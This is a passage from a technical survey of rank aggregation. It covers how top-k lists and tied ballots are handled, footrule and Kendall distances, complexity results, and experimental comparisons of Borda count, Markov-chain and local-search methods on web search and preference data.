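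*Fairness in Aggregation* (Chakraborty, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2026) still uses the k + 1 convention. It combines full rankings into a top-k list in which each group of candidates has at least a minimum and at most a maximum share of the places, and it treats every candidate left off the list as if it stood at k + 1. The paper proves that, even with these quotas, the matching problem can be written as a linear program that always has an optimal solution in whole numbers, so a computer can solve it exactly in polynomial time. For a full combined ranking with quotas on its top k places, the paper gives an algorithm that comes within a factor of 2 of the best footrule total. The best earlier factor was 3.

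Mathieu and Mauras (2018), in *How to aggregate Top-lists*, complete each top-k list in the way that brings it closest to the combined ranking. They put the unlisted items below the listed ones, in the order the combined ranking gives them, so they don't have to choose positions for unlisted items in advance. The costs still separate, as the matching requires, even though the completed position of an unlisted item depends on other items.

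1. The footrule distance adds up how far items are too high and how far they are too low. These two sums are always equal, because the places are the same in both rankings.
2. An unlisted item can be too high in the combined ranking but never too low, since its completed position is already below all the listed items.
3. All the "too low" displacement therefore belongs to listed items, whose positions the list fixes. Doubling it gives the whole distance.

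An item listed at position r adds 2(p − r) to the total if the combined ranking places it at a position p below r, and nothing if it is placed at r or above. Unlisted items add nothing directly. The matching algorithm minimises this total, and the resulting ranking has at most twice the smallest possible total Kendall distance, as for full rankings.

Whether a combined ranking is good can depend on whether the lists are read as incomplete lists or top-k lists. Suppose three search engines return the pages "a, b", and a fourth returns eight other pages in the order c to j. SFO puts a fifth and b last. If these are incomplete lists, that is a good answer, because no list compares a or b with the other pages and the combined ranking agrees with every list. If they are top-k lists, three of the four engines rank a and b above everything else. Mathieu and Mauras's method puts a first and b second,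 and so does the matching algorithm with unlisted pages at their average place.

Kemeny's rule remains hard to compute when short lists are read as top-k lists. Mathieu and Mauras cite a proof by Nir Ailon that minimising the total Kendall distance is NP-hard even when every list has exactly two items, but they show that polynomial-time algorithms can come as close to the optimum as one likes. If every list has k items, it is enough to sort the items by how many lists include them, then find the best order for the first few by exact search. This works because, for items far down the ranking, how often they appear matters much more than where they appear. For lists of four and a total distance at most a third above the optimum, the exact search covers only the first 12 items, however many there are.

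### Borda count with unlisted items

Borda count also needs a position for every item. One proposal, which Dwork and colleagues found in *The Economist*, is to share the leftover points equally among the unlisted items. If a viewer ranks two films out of ten, the first gets 9 points, the second gets 8, and the other eight each get 3.5, the average of 0 to 7. This is the same as giving each unlisted item the average of the remaining positions.

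The method does well on top-k lists but can go badly wrong on incomplete ones. Suppose nine viewers have each seen film x and one other film, different for each viewer, and all nine preferred the other film. Film x gets 9 × 8 = 72 points. Every other film gets 9 points from the viewer who saw it and 3.5 from each of the eight who haven't, totalling 37. So x ranks first even though it lost all nine comparisons. Giving unlisted films no points widens the gap to 72 against 9.

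Averaging an item's positions only over the lists that include it fixes this example, since x then averages 2 and every other film averages 1. But this method can fail badly on top-k lists. Mathieu and Mauras give a case with two items, where item 1 appears alone in 999 of 1,000 lists, and the last list has item 2 first and item 1 second. Item 2 has an average position of 1 and item 1 has 1.001, so the method puts item 2 first, contradicting 999 of the 1,000 lists. Sorting by how many lists include an item can fail in a similar way. If 999 lists have item 1 above item 2 and one list has item 2 alone, item 2 appears in more lists and so ranks first.

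Mathieu and Mauras prove that the average-position method has a total Kendall distance at most 4α + 2 times the best possible, where α is the number of lists that include the most popular item divided by the number that include the least popular. If all items are equally popular, the factor is 6, close to Borda count's factor of 5 on full rankings. When coverage is very uneven, α is large and the guarantee becomes very weak. A better proof would not fix this, because the two-item example shows that the method itself can do badly. Mathieu and Mauras fix the method by first sorting the items into groups of roughly equal popularity and then using average positions within each group. The factor is then 8e + 4, or about 26, whatever the coverage.

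In the paper's own example, with eight items and four lists of four items each, the best possible average Kendall distance is 5.1. The average-position method scores 6.3 and ranks first an item that appears on only one of the four lists. Grouping items by popularity before averaging lowers the distance to 5.8, and the footrule method also scores 5.8. These differences come from a single made-up profile, but the mistake is typical of averaging positions, which favors an item with one excellent position and no others over an item that every list places second.

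Dwork and colleagues conclude that every way of scoring unlisted items gives undesirable outcomes in some cases. This is partly why they used random walks, including MC4. A walk needs only the comparisons in the lists, and if no list compares two items, it can still link them through a chain of other comparisons.

### The best case over all completions

Ties and missing preferences raise a similar question. A judge who ranks a above b and has no view on c has not chosen among c, a, b and a, c, b and a, b, c. Brandenburg, Gleißner and Hofmeier (2011), in *The Nearest Neighbor Spearman Footrule Distance for Bucket, Interval, and Partial Orders*, accept any of the three without penalty. They call a full ranking that contradicts none of a voter's preferences a total extension. The nearest-neighbour footrule distance between two orders is the smallest footrule distance between a total extension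 of one and a total extension of the other:

F_NN(κ, μ) = min F(τ, σ), over all total extensions τ of κ and σ of μ.

The nearest-neighbour distance is not a metric. A metric is zero only between identical objects, and it satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that going from one object to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. If a voter ties a, b and c, that voter accepts any order, so the tied ranking is at distance 0 from both the ranking a, b, c and its reversal c, b, a. The first condition fails because the tied ranking is not identical to either of them. The triangle inequality fails because the distance between the two full rankings is 4, but going through the tied ranking gives a total of 0.

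In practice, this failure means that if one voter ties everything, two completely opposed rankings can both be perfect for that voter. Whether this is a defect depends on what a tie means. It seems right for a voter with no opinion, since no order should disappoint that voter. But a voter who believes the items are equally good might reasonably object to any ranking that separates them.

The distance between two bucket orders is easy to calculate because each order can break the other's ties. Suppose one voter ties a, b and c and puts d last, while another ranks b first, then a and d together, then c. Breaking the first voter's ties with the second's order gives b, a, c, d, and breaking the second voter's tie with the first's order gives b, a, d, c, so the nearest-neighbour distance is 2. If both voters tie the same two items, those items can go in either order, as long as it is the same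 in both rankings.

Brandenburg and colleagues place interval orders between bucket orders and partial orders in generality. In an interval order, each item has an interval, and a voter prefers x to y only if x's interval ends before y's begins. For example, a wine taster might give each wine a range of possible ranks and place one wine above another only when their ranges don't overlap. The table gives their results for the nearest-neighbour footrule, where "linear" means that the running time grows in proportion to the number of items.

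| Task | Full rankings | Bucket orders | Interval orders | Partial orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to a full ranking | Linear | Linear | Linear | NP-complete |
| Distance to a bucket order | Linear | Linear | Left open | NP-complete |
| Distance to an interval order | Linear | Left open | Left open | NP-complete |
| Combining many | Polynomial, by matching | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

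Given a full ranking and an interval order, the algorithm fills the places from the top. At each place it considers the items with no unplaced items above them in the interval order. If the full ranking puts one of them at this place or earlier, the algorithm places that item. If it puts them all later, the algorithm picks the item whose interval ends first, since that item must come before the most other items.

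For partial orders, no such simple rule works. The proof is a reduction from the clique problem, which asks whether a given network contains k points that are all joined to one another. Every point and every link of the network becomes an item, and the partial order requires each link to come below the two points it joins. The full ranking has the links at the top, then a block of filler, then the points. The filler is so long that the distance depends almost entirely on how many items cross it. Extra items that the partial order forces above the points and links fill most of the room above the filler, leaving k + k(k−1)/2 places. The completion closest to the full ranking puts as many links as possible in those places, but each link must have both its points above it. The places can therefore hold k(k−1)/2 links only if the network has k points that are all joined to one another. A fast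 way to compute the distance would therefore also solve the clique problem.

Combining rankings is therefore hard even with two voters, if one has a partial order and the other a full ranking. The footrule distance between full rankings satisfies the triangle inequality, so the smallest total for two voters equals the nearest-neighbour distance between them, which the clique proof shows is hard to compute. In their companion report, Brandenburg and colleagues prove the same for Kendall distance. With two full rankings, either ballot is optimal under both distances.

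The companion report also considers the most pessimistic approach, the Hausdorff distance, which measures from a full ranking to the farthest total extension of a partial order instead of the nearest. It is a metric, but it makes the calculations harder still. With four voters who have partial orders, minimising the total Hausdorff version of Kendall distance is hard for NP and also for coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers are easy to verify. Anyone can check a proposed solution under the nearest-neighbour distance using the completions supplied with it, but checking one under the Hausdorff distance requires making sure that no other completion is farther away.

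### Why tied ballots are hard to combine

Bucket orders stand out in the table because comparing two of them is easy but combining many is hard. Brandenburg and colleagues prove the hardness by recasting an NP-complete network problem as one of combining bucket orders. The network problem is to arrange the points of a network along a line so that the total length of the links is as large as possible.

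For n points, the election has n + 2 candidates, which are the points themselves and two extra candidates, x₁ and x₂. Many identical voters put x₁ first, x₂ last and all the points tied in between. There are enough of these voters that any competitive ranking has to begin with x₁ and end with x₂, and they add nothing to the total for such a ranking. Each link between two points u and v adds two more voters, one who puts u first and v last and one who puts v first and u last. Both tie all the other candidates.

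Now consider what such a pair of voters adds to the total. Moving u and v to the two ends, in whichever order, shifts each candidate outside the stretch between them by one place and leaves each candidate inside it where it was. The costs of u and v themselves always add up to the same amount. The farther apart u and v are, the fewer candidates shift, and the pair's total comes to

4n + 4 − 2d,

where d is the distance between u and v in the combined ranking. Minimising the footrule total therefore maximises the total length of the links. For a network of three points in which q has links to p and r, the order p, q, r costs 14 + 14 = 28, and the order q, p, r costs 14 + 12 = 26. The better ranking puts q at one end.

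Top-k lists are also bucket orders, with all the unlisted items tied at the bottom, yet Mathieu and Mauras can combine them by matching under the same best-case distance. Because the tied items come last, listed items can only push them down, and every such push is counted in the cost of some listed item. When the tied items are in the middle, one item can push them down by moving to the top while another pushes them up by moving to the bottom. The two pushes cancel for the items between, so the cost of one moved item depends on where the other is. This difficulty arises only when a voter singles out both favourites and least favourites, as in surveys that ask for "best and worst" choices.

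There are guarantees for approximate solutions. The inequality between the footrule and Kendall distances carries over to the nearest-neighbour versions:

K_NN ≤ F_NN ≤ 2K_NN.

An algorithm that comes within some factor of the best Kendall total therefore comes within twice that factor of the best footrule total. Ailon had already found a method with a factor of 2 for combining bucket orders under Kendall distance, and a randomised one with a factor of 1.5, so the footrule factors are 4 and 3. For the distance between a full ranking and a partial order, the 2011 report doubled a factor of 3 to get 6, which Brandenburg and colleagues later lowered to 4. They also showed that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable, which means that any part of the running time that grows faster than a polynomial depends only on a chosen parameter, not on the number of items.

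*A note on generalized rank aggregation* (2009) covers ballots with any set of acceptable orders, whether or not the set comes from ties. The algorithm has to choose one order from each voter as well as a combined ranking. When all L voters order the same items, a simple greedy method gives a total number of disagreements at most 2 − 2/L times the minimum, or 1.5 times with four voters.

### Tied items at their average position

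In *Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties*, Ronald Fagin, Ravi Kumar and three co-authors explain that a database ranks its records by sorting on a field, and many fields have only a few distinct values. For example, sorting a thousand restaurants by a rating of one to five stars leaves at least two hundred of them in a single tie. They give each tied item the average of the places the tied items occupy together. In the ballot "b, then a and d, then c", b is at 1, a and d are both at 2.5, and c is at 4.

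Every item now has a definite position on every ballot, so the footrule is again a sum of absolute differences. If a voter has item c at the average position q, putting c in place p adds |p − q| to the total, wherever the other items go. Adding these amounts over all voters gives the entry for c and p in the cost table, and the matching algorithm then finds the best full ranking, even when positions are fractional. The distance is also a metric, because it is the ordinary sum of absolute differences between two lists of numbers.

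The hard election for the line-arrangement puzzle is easy under this convention. One voter in each pair ranks u first and the other ranks it in place n + 2, so wherever u goes, its distances from those two places add up to n + 1. The same is true of v, and the tied candidates all sit at the midpoint. The total therefore no longer depends on the distance between u and v. This means the hardness result depends on the best-case treatment of ties.

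The two treatments differ in the distances they give as well as in speed. For the earlier three-way tie, the nearest-neighbour distance to the order a, b, c is 0 and the Hausdorff distance is 4. The average-position treatment puts all three items at position 2, which gives a distance of 2 to every order. The voter still has no influence on the result, but now adds 2 to the total distance of every order.

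Such fixed amounts can be large. With a top-2 list and ten items, a combined ranking that agrees completely with the list is still at a distance of 16 from it under the average-position convention, because the eight unlisted items can't all be at position 6.5. The distance is 28 under the k + 1 convention and 0 under Mathieu and Mauras's. Footrule totals from studies that treat ties differently are therefore not comparable, even on identical data.

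The difference between the average-position and nearest-neighbour distances is not always a constant that one could subtract. Suppose a voter puts u first and v last, and ties x, y and w in between. Any ranking that agrees with the voter has an average-position distance of 2 and a nearest-neighbour distance of 0. The ranking x, y, w, u, v has a distance of 6 under both measures, so the penalty for moving u down is 4 under the first and 6 under the second.

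Average positions can also mislead when the missing items are truly unknown. In the nine-viewer example, footrule aggregation with unseen films placed at 6.5 ranks film x second out of ten, although it lost every comparison. The method counts x's nine second places as strong evidence, even though each was second out of two.

### A Kendall distance that charges for ties

Kendall distance does not specify how to count a pair that one voter ties and another does not. Fagin and colleagues introduce a penalty p between 0 and 1 for such pairs. Their distance, K^(p), adds 1 for each pair that two rankings put in opposite orders, p for each pair that only one of them ties, and 0 for any other pair. Bansal and Fernández-Baca (2008) describe K^(p) and the Hausdorff version of Kendall distance as especially well suited to combining rankings.

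For top-k lists, Fagin and colleagues apply the penalty p to two items that both appear on one list and are both missing from the other. The remaining cases follow from ranking listed items above unlisted ones, so if one list has i and not j, and the other has j and not i, the pair counts as a full disagreement. Setting p = 0 is optimistic and gives the smallest Kendall distance over all completions of the two lists. Setting p = 1/2 is neutral and gives the average over all completions, which also equals the Hausdorff distance.

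Another reason to choose p = 1/2 is that it is the smallest value for which K^(p) satisfies the triangle inequality. The rankings a, b and b, a are at distance 1 from each other, and each is at distance p from a tie, so the inequality requires 2p ≥ 1. When p ≥ 1/2, it holds for each pair of items and therefore for the sum over all pairs. Doubling K^(1/2) gives the distance that Kemeny and Snell derived from their axioms.

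This argument assumes that all the rankings cover the same items. Fagin and colleagues compare two lists using only the items on at least one of them, since the number of pages on the web is unknown. Take the top-2 lists "1, 2", "1, 3" and "3, 4". The distance is 1 between the first and second, 2 between the second and third, and 4 + 2p between the first and third, so the triangle inequality fails for every p. If all four items counted in every comparison, these distances would be 1 + 2p, 2 + 2p and 4 + 2p, and the inequality would hold when p is at least 1/2.

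Fagin and colleagues don't consider the failure serious. They prove that K^(p), the footrule with a location parameter and several of their other distances for top-k lists are all within constant factors of one another, independent of k, so they think the choice among them matters little. But the proof only bounds the ratios between the distances, and minimizing two distances that differ by a factor of 2 can easily produce different combined rankings.

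If the combined ranking must be full, the penalty p doesn't affect which ranking wins, because each pair that a voter ties adds p to the cost of every candidate ranking. The penalty matters when the combined ranking may contain ties. Suppose four voters prefer a to b, three prefer b to a and three tie them. At p = 1/2, ranking a above b costs 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 and tying them costs 7 × 0.5 = 3.5, so the tie wins. At p = 0, tying all the items costs nothing whatever the voters' rankings, so the rule is useless.

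Allowing ties in the output also increases the number of rankings to search. *Accurate algorithms for identifying the median ranking* gives an approximate formula for the number of rankings with ties. For four items there are 75, compared with 24 without ties, and for ten items there are about 102 million, compared with 3.6 million. In the branch-and-bound method that the paper sets out to speed up, a pair that a voter has not ranked adds nothing to the matrix of pairwise preferences. This amounts to using the induced Kendall distance. Like the induced footrule, it gives an item that few voters have ranked very little influence on the total, so a few ballots can decide the item's position.

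## Experiments on web search results, scored by agreement with the inputs

Search engines return short lists that overlap only a little, so web search is a good test of how a rule handles missing items. Dwork and colleagues sent general queries such as "cheese", "lyme disease" and "parallel architecture" to seven engines, including AltaVista, Google and Lycos, and kept each engine's top 100 results. They mention 38 queries but list 37, which later researchers reused.

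### How little the engines overlapped

The average query produced 423 different pages.

| Engines that returned the page | Average number of pages | Share of all pages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 284.5 | 67% |
| 2 | 84.0 | 20% |
| 3 | 27.2 | 6% |
| 4 | 12.9 | 3% |
| 5 | 8.1 | 2% |
| 6 | 4.7 | 1% |
| 7 | 1.8 | 0.4% |

About 284 of the 423 pages were returned by only one engine, and fewer than two were returned by all seven. Dwork and colleagues counted two results as the same page only if their addresses matched, so the true overlap may have been somewhat larger.

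The table implies that an engine returned about 95 pages per query. Seven lists of that length can cover at most about 31,000 pairs, but 423 pages form about 89,000. So no engine ranked both pages in nearly two-thirds of the pairs.

Pages that only one engine returned fill about 43% of the places on the lists. If these pages are spread evenly, about two-thirds of the comparisons within a list involve at least one of them and so can't be checked against any other engine's list.

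This weakens Dwork and colleagues' argument for trusting agreement between engines. They assume that when a majority of the engines comparing two pages prefers one of them, most human evaluators would prefer it too. The assumption is plausible when five engines out of seven agree, but here the majority is usually a single engine.

### Scores for six methods

Dwork and colleagues scored each combined ranking by its average distance from the engines' lists. They used the induced Kendall and induced footrule distances, which ignore pages a list omits, and the scaled footrule on which SFO is based. All three range from 0 (complete agreement) to about 1. A random order would average 0.5 on the Kendall distance and about 0.67 on the other two.

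| Method | Induced Kendall | Induced footrule | Scaled footrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 0.221 | 0.353 | 0.440 |
| MC1 | 0.133 | 0.216 | 0.292 |
| MC2 | 0.131 | 0.213 | 0.287 |
| MC3 | 0.116 | 0.186 | 0.239 |
| SFO | 0.112 | 0.168 | 0.137 |
| MC4 | 0.105 | 0.151 | 0.181 |

MC4 reversed about one in ten of the pairs that an engine had ordered, and Borda count reversed more than one in five. The average Kendall correlations with the engines' rankings were 0.79 for MC4, 0.78 for SFO and 0.56 for Borda count.

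MC4 does best on only two of the three distances, although Dwork and colleagues conclude that it "outperforms all others". SFO clearly wins on the scaled footrule, which is almost exactly the quantity it minimises. MC4 relies on majority comparisons between pairs, which gives it an advantage on the Kendall distance, but its lead over SFO there is only seven pairs in a thousand. The paper reports averages without any measure of spread, so a few unusual queries could account for a lead that small. They are much less likely to account for Borda count's large deficit on every distance.

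The other three Markov chain rules also beat Borda count. MC1 moves to a page drawn at random from all those that any engine ranks at least as high as the current page. MC2 picks an engine that lists the current page, then a page that this engine ranks at least as high. MC3 also picks an engine first, but draws a page from that engine's whole list and moves only if that page ranks higher than the current one.

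These three rules have no worst-case guarantee, even with three items. Daniel Freund and David Williamson's *Rank Aggregation* gives an example in which one voter ranks c, a, b and all the others rank a, b, c. No voter ranks b above a, so the walk can move from a only to c, and in the long run it spends more time on c than on b. All three rules therefore put c above b, although every voter but one prefers b to c. The rules still did better than Borda count on search results.

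### Why Borda count scored badly

Dwork and colleagues don't specify how many points their Borda count gave to unlisted pages, though they mention sharing the leftover points equally.

Suppose a query has 423 pages and each of seven engines lists 100. If the unlisted pages share the remaining points equally, a page gets 422 points from an engine that ranks it first, 323 from one that ranks it hundredth and 161 from one that omits it. A page that one engine ranks first and the others omit gets 422 + 6 × 161 = 1,388 points. A page that two engines rank hundredth and the others omit gets 2 × 323 + 5 × 161 = 1,451. Every page on two lists therefore scores higher than every page on only one. Giving unlisted pages no points has the same effect, since 2 × 323 is more than 422.

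This is reasonable if the lists are top-k lists, because two engines have put the page among their best hundred. But the induced distances ignore unlisted pages, so using that information doesn't improve Borda count's score. The score gets worse whenever Borda count moves a page above others that the same engine ranked higher.

A rough calculation suggests that this could account for most of Borda count's Kendall score. If Borda count puts all the single-engine pages below the shared ones and otherwise keeps each engine's order, and the single-engine pages are spread evenly through the lists, then about 49% of the pairs on a list mix a shared page with a single-engine page, and Borda count reverses half of them. That gives a Kendall distance of about 0.24, against the measured 0.221. The same calculation overestimates the induced footrule by more, giving 0.49 against the measured 0.353. Shared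 pages probably sit higher on the lists than single-engine pages, which would lower both estimates.

The MC3 result also suggests that Borda count's problem was the unlisted pages more than the use of average positions. On full rankings, a single step of MC3 from a random starting point orders the items exactly as Borda count does. On the search results, MC3 scored 0.116, about half of Borda count's distance. MC3 compares a page only with others on the same list, so it doesn't have to assign positions to missing pages. The comparison is imperfect because MC3 orders pages by the long-run behaviour of the random walk instead of a single step.

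Local Kemenization, which moves an item up past neighbours that a majority ranks below it, lowered Borda count's Kendall distance only from 0.221 to 0.214 and MC4's from 0.105 to 0.104. After this repair, no swap of neighbouring pages could improve the Borda ranking, yet its distance was still about twice MC4's.

Missing comparisons probably explain this too. A rising page stops when it reaches a page that no engine has compared with it, and most pairs of web pages have not been compared. Dwork and colleagues give an example of the repair failing badly on incomplete lists. If 100 lists read "c, a", one reads "a, b" and one reads "b, c", the repair leaves the ranking a, b, c unchanged. Its total Kendall distance is 100, while the total for c, a, b is 1.

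### Whether combining lists pushed spam down

Dwork and colleagues also checked where SFO and MC4, followed by local Kemenization, placed nine pages that they considered spam and that had fooled at least two engines. They judged both methods "quite effective".

However, SFO would have placed most of these pages lower whether or not they were spam, because it is designed to keep a page's relative position and the combined list is about four times as long as each engine's. Four engines ranked one organic food site 84th, 19th, 1st and 17th, a median of 18 out of 100. The same relative position in a list of 423 is about 76th, and SFO put the site 77th. Three engines ranked another page 9th, 63rd and 11th. Its median rank of 11 corresponds to about 47th place, and SFO put it 49th.

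MC4 demoted these two pages to 93rd and 121st, but it demoted a third page, with ranks of 11, 14, 26 and 13, only to 36th. The researchers don't compare these pages with ordinary ones that started from similar ranks, so the results don't show that either method singles out spam. They also give no placements for Borda count.

### Larger comparisons on completed lists

Later researchers turned the engines' results for the same 37 queries into full rankings. In *Rank Aggregation: Together We're Strong*, Schalekamp and van Zuylen (2009) compared rules based on positions, sorting and local search, and tried feeding one method's output into another. Freund and Williamson say MC4 beat Borda count in these tests, along with several pivoting methods, which sort items into those above and below a chosen item according to majority preference.

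Schalekamp and van Zuylen tested a version of MC4 that differs from the 2001 version by adding a small chance of jumping to a random item at each step. Freund and Williamson give a profile on which MC4 fails badly without such jumps, and show that it does not with them. When the chance of jumping is very close to 1, the rule gives an order that Copeland's rule could also give.

Ali and Meila ran a larger comparison, with 104 algorithms and combinations on 49 datasets. For 37 of the datasets, they sent the queries to four commercial search engines and completed each top-100 list by adding the missing pages at the end in random order. Another dataset covered 59 skiers over 16 runs of women's giant slalom in the 2008–09 World Cup season. The remaining 11 were simulated. Eight used the Mallows model, one consisted of random orders, and two used the Plackett-Luce model, which fills the places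 from the top, choosing each item with a probability proportional to its weight among those left.

The experiments measured each ranking's total Kendall distance to the completed lists. An exact solver found the smallest possible total distance on every dataset, so the experiments also measured how far each method was from the optimum.

Borda count was the fastest useful method, and Ali and Meila report that its disagreement with the input rankings was never more than 2.5% above the minimum. Copeland's rule always gave less disagreement than Borda count but took longer, about ten times as long on the search data. Local search gave the best results for the time spent. It takes each item in turn, moves it to the place that gives the least disagreement, and stops when no move helps.

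Local search can improve some rankings that local Kemenization cannot, because it can move an item past several others at once. In the earlier 21-voter example, local Kemenization leaves the ranking x, z, y unchanged, but local search can move y to the top, which gives the lowest possible total.

On the search data, local search came within 0.05% of the optimum on average and ran a hundred to a thousand times faster than the exact solver. Ali and Meila estimate that a single run finds the optimum about half the time, so if runs failed independently, five runs from different starting rankings would all miss it about once in 32 attempts. But Ali and Meila also found that the result depended much more on the dataset than on the starting ranking, so if one run misses the optimum for a query, the others may well miss it too.

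The 2.5% figure for Borda count also needs some caution. Elsewhere in the paper, Ali and Meila call its results on the search data "significantly worse" and put the possible gain from slower methods at up to 10–12%. They don't reconcile these figures. Even with a 12% gap, though, Borda count looks far better than it did in 2001, when its Kendall distance was more than double MC4's.

### Strong, weak and no consensus

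Ali and Meila recommend different methods for their three regimes of agreement.

| Regime | Examples | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Strong consensus | Simulated votes clustered around one ranking | Use Borda count |
| Weak consensus | Search results, ski races | Use local search, or an exact method if time allows |
| No consensus | Random votes, or voters split into opposed camps | Report that no ranking summarises the votes well |

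When the input rankings agree strongly, many methods find the best ranking, and when they don't agree at all, most rankings score about the same. A slow method gains little in either case. In between, some rankings score clearly better than others, but a simple method can miss them. In the search data, for example, the engines agreed more about the top places than the lower ones.

Ali and Meila suggest a quick test of whether a slower method is worth running. Adding up the size of the minority on every pair gives a lower limit on any ranking's total disagreement with the votes. If Borda count's total is close to this limit, a slower method can improve on it only slightly. In the five-voter example, Borda count's total is 5 and the limit is 4, a ratio of 1.25, and Kemeny's rule reaches the limit. The ratio was below 1.02 on the simulated votes and highest on the search data.

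A high ratio does not guarantee that a better ranking exists, because majority cycles can make the lower limit unreachable. In the earlier three-voter cycle, the lower limit is 3, but the best ranking costs 4. Borda count ties all three items, so depending on how the tie is broken, it may return a best ranking, whose ratio is 4/3.

When there is no consensus, a ranking's low disagreement with the votes can mean very little. Ali and Meila simulated 100 votes on 50 items from a Mallows model with θ = 0.001, which is almost random. The ranking that generated the votes disagreed with them about 6% more than the best-scoring ranking they found. Searching harder for agreement had therefore fitted random errors in the votes and moved away from the ranking that generated them.

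Two rankings that agree almost equally well with the inputs can also differ greatly from each other. Many of the search queries had several Kemeny rankings, and when the inputs show little consensus, the approximate methods can produce very different orders. Ali and Meila therefore consider it "futile and misleading" to read meaning into any one of them. If a ranking is still needed, they recommend a fast rule such as Borda count or Copeland's, and suggest choosing the rule on social grounds, such as whether voters can understand it.

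### What completing the lists did to Borda count's score

Borda count may have looked poor in 2001 and good a decade later because the experiments switched from incomplete lists to completed ones. The four engines together returned about 315 different pages per query on average, so each completed list had about 100 pages the engine had ranked and 215 in random order.

- In about 10% of the pairs, the engine listed both pages and chose their order.
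- In about 43%, it listed one page and not the other.
- In the remaining 46% or so, it listed neither page, and chance decided the order.

The 2001 Kendall score counted only pairs of the first kind. Ali and Meila's score counts all three kinds, so nine-tenths of its total comes from the other two.

In 2001, Borda count reversed 22.1% of the pairs that the engines had ordered and MC4 reversed 10.5%, a gap of 11.6 percentage points. If the gap were the same in the four-engine data, it would amount to about 1.2% of all the pairs on the completed lists. A ranking chosen without knowledge of the random orders disagrees with about half of the randomly ordered pairs, or 23% of all pairs. Borda count's extra disagreement would therefore be at most about 5% of the total.

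Pairs in which an engine lists only one of the two pages lower the percentage further. If two engines each list a page that the other omits, they contradict each other on that pair, so every ranking disagrees with one of them. Borda count also does well on these pairs because it puts pages with several listings above pages with one. A gap of a few percent in Ali and Meila's data is therefore consistent with the twofold gap of 2001.

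The rule changed little, assuming that Dwork and colleagues shared the leftover points equally, because a page in a random place below the top 100 gets the same number of points on average as from equal sharing. But the random places add noise. For a page that only one engine listed, the noise from the other three lists is larger than the difference in points between that engine's first and last results. If one engine ranks two pages first and hundredth and no other engine lists either, Borda count reverses their order about one time in four. Completing the lists may therefore have made Borda count worse at preserving the engines' own orders, even though its score improved.

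The random orders may also exaggerate the advantage of slower methods. A method that searches for the ranking with the least disagreement can fit chance patterns in the random orders, which reduces disagreement with the input lists without making the ranking a better summary of the engines' results. Part of the "weak consensus" in the search data also comes from completing the lists at random, since nearly half the pairs on each list are in random order.

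The ski data have the opposite problem. Ali and Meila put skiers who missed a race below everyone who took part and ordered them alphabetically. Skiers who missed the same races therefore appear in the same order in all of them, which adds agreement unrelated to how well they ski. A good skier who missed several races also looks worse than one who finished last in all of them.

The two sets of search results differ in other ways, including the number of engines and the years of collection. The arithmetic shows that the change of score could explain Borda count's recovery, but it may not be the only cause, because neither group scored the same combined rankings both ways. Neither score measures whether a ranking puts useful pages near the top, which requires people to judge the pages' relevance.

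## Preference data from people: elections, film ratings and sushi

People who rank things by hand produce short lists, gaps and ties. Most people could rank ten kinds of sushi, but few would rank a hundred. Toshihiro Kamishima's sushi survey, a standard test set for rank aggregation, covers both cases. PrefLib's *Sushi Data (00014)* (2014) divides it into three files, which appear below with two other large sources of preference data.

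| Data | Voters | Items | What the ballots leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi, ten kinds | 5,000 | 10 | Nothing |
| Sushi, 100 kinds | 5,000 | 100 | Each person ranked only ten kinds |
| Sushi scores | 5,000 | 100 | Scores run from 0 to 4, so ties are common |
| American Psychological Association (APA) elections, 1998–2009 | 13,318 to 20,239 per election | 5 | Voters may rank as few candidates as they like |
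| Netflix ratings, 2002–2005 | 480,189 | 17,770 | The average user rated 1.2% of the films, on a five-level scale |

*Globally-Optimal Greedy Experiment Selection for Active Sequential Estimation* (2024) converts the 5,000 voters' lists in the second sushi file into 225,000 pairwise comparisons. The 100 kinds of sushi form 4,950 pairs, so the average is about 45 comparisons per pair, but some pairs have none.

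Ballots in ordinary elections are often incomplete too. In the APA's 1980 election, only 5,738 of 15,449 voters (37%) ranked all five candidates. The Netflix data have both missing ratings and ties. An average user rated about 209 films on a five-level scale, so at least about a fifth of that user's pairs of films are tied.

Mattei and Walsh introduced the library in *PREFLIB* to give researchers a common source of preference data. Many of its files are hard to use with rules that need full rankings. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) lists the datasets available at the end of 2020 and gives reasons for rejecting many of them. A set of American election surveys had too many ties, and the Minneapolis ballots were incomplete. The Oakland and San Francisco files contained votes such as "1,1,1", which seem to name one candidate three times.

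Researchers who want full rankings from incomplete data have to add preferences or remove them. *Putting a Compass on the Map of Elections* (2021) filled in the missing candidates on incomplete ballots and produced eleven usable datasets. Boehmer and Schaar instead deleted candidates and voters, which changes the mix of preferences that remain. For example, their daily Spotify elections include only songs that charted in every remaining country, so they leave out any disagreement about local hits.

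### How much the voters agree

To compare their datasets, Boehmer and Schaar drew 500 elections from each of twelve datasets, all with 15 candidates and 30 voters. They picked the voters at random with replacement, so one voter can appear several times in an election. The table gives some of their average Kendall distances, converted into correlations. The last column gives the average correlation between the voters and a Kemeny ranking, which is the highest average any single ranking can reach.

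| "Voters" | Pairs on which all voters agree | Correlation between two voters | Correlation with a Kemeny ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly rankings of fighters | 89% | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Days of one month's Spotify chart | 74% | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Countries' Spotify charts on one day | 14% | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Laps of a Formula 1 race | 5% | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Stages of a Tour de France | 8% | 0.28 | 0.46 |
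| Indicators of national happiness | 0.3% | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Indicators of city life | 0.1% | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The high figures at the top come partly from rankings that depend on earlier ones. For example, tennis players keep their ranking points for about a year, so each week's list closely resembles the last. In Boehmer and Schaar's data, the Kendall distance between two weekly tennis rankings had a correlation of 0.93 with the time between them. Fifty weekly rankings therefore contain far less information than rankings from fifty independent judges.

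The cities are at the opposite extreme. Only twelve indicators serve as voters, so about one pair of sampled voters in twelve is the same indicator counted twice. Without those pairs, the average correlation between two indicators is about −0.02, roughly what random rankings would give. A Kemeny ranking still has an average correlation of 0.24 with the voters, because it can fit the chance patterns and repeated votes in each sample.

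Voters in these elections agree more about the best and worst candidates than about those in the middle. With 15 candidates, two voters' top eight share 6.1 names on average, and so do their bottom eight. Their middle eight share 5.3, compared with 4.3 expected by chance. Much of the disagreement among reasonable combined rankings may therefore lie in the middle of the list, where the order matters least to someone choosing a winner.

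### How often majorities form cycles

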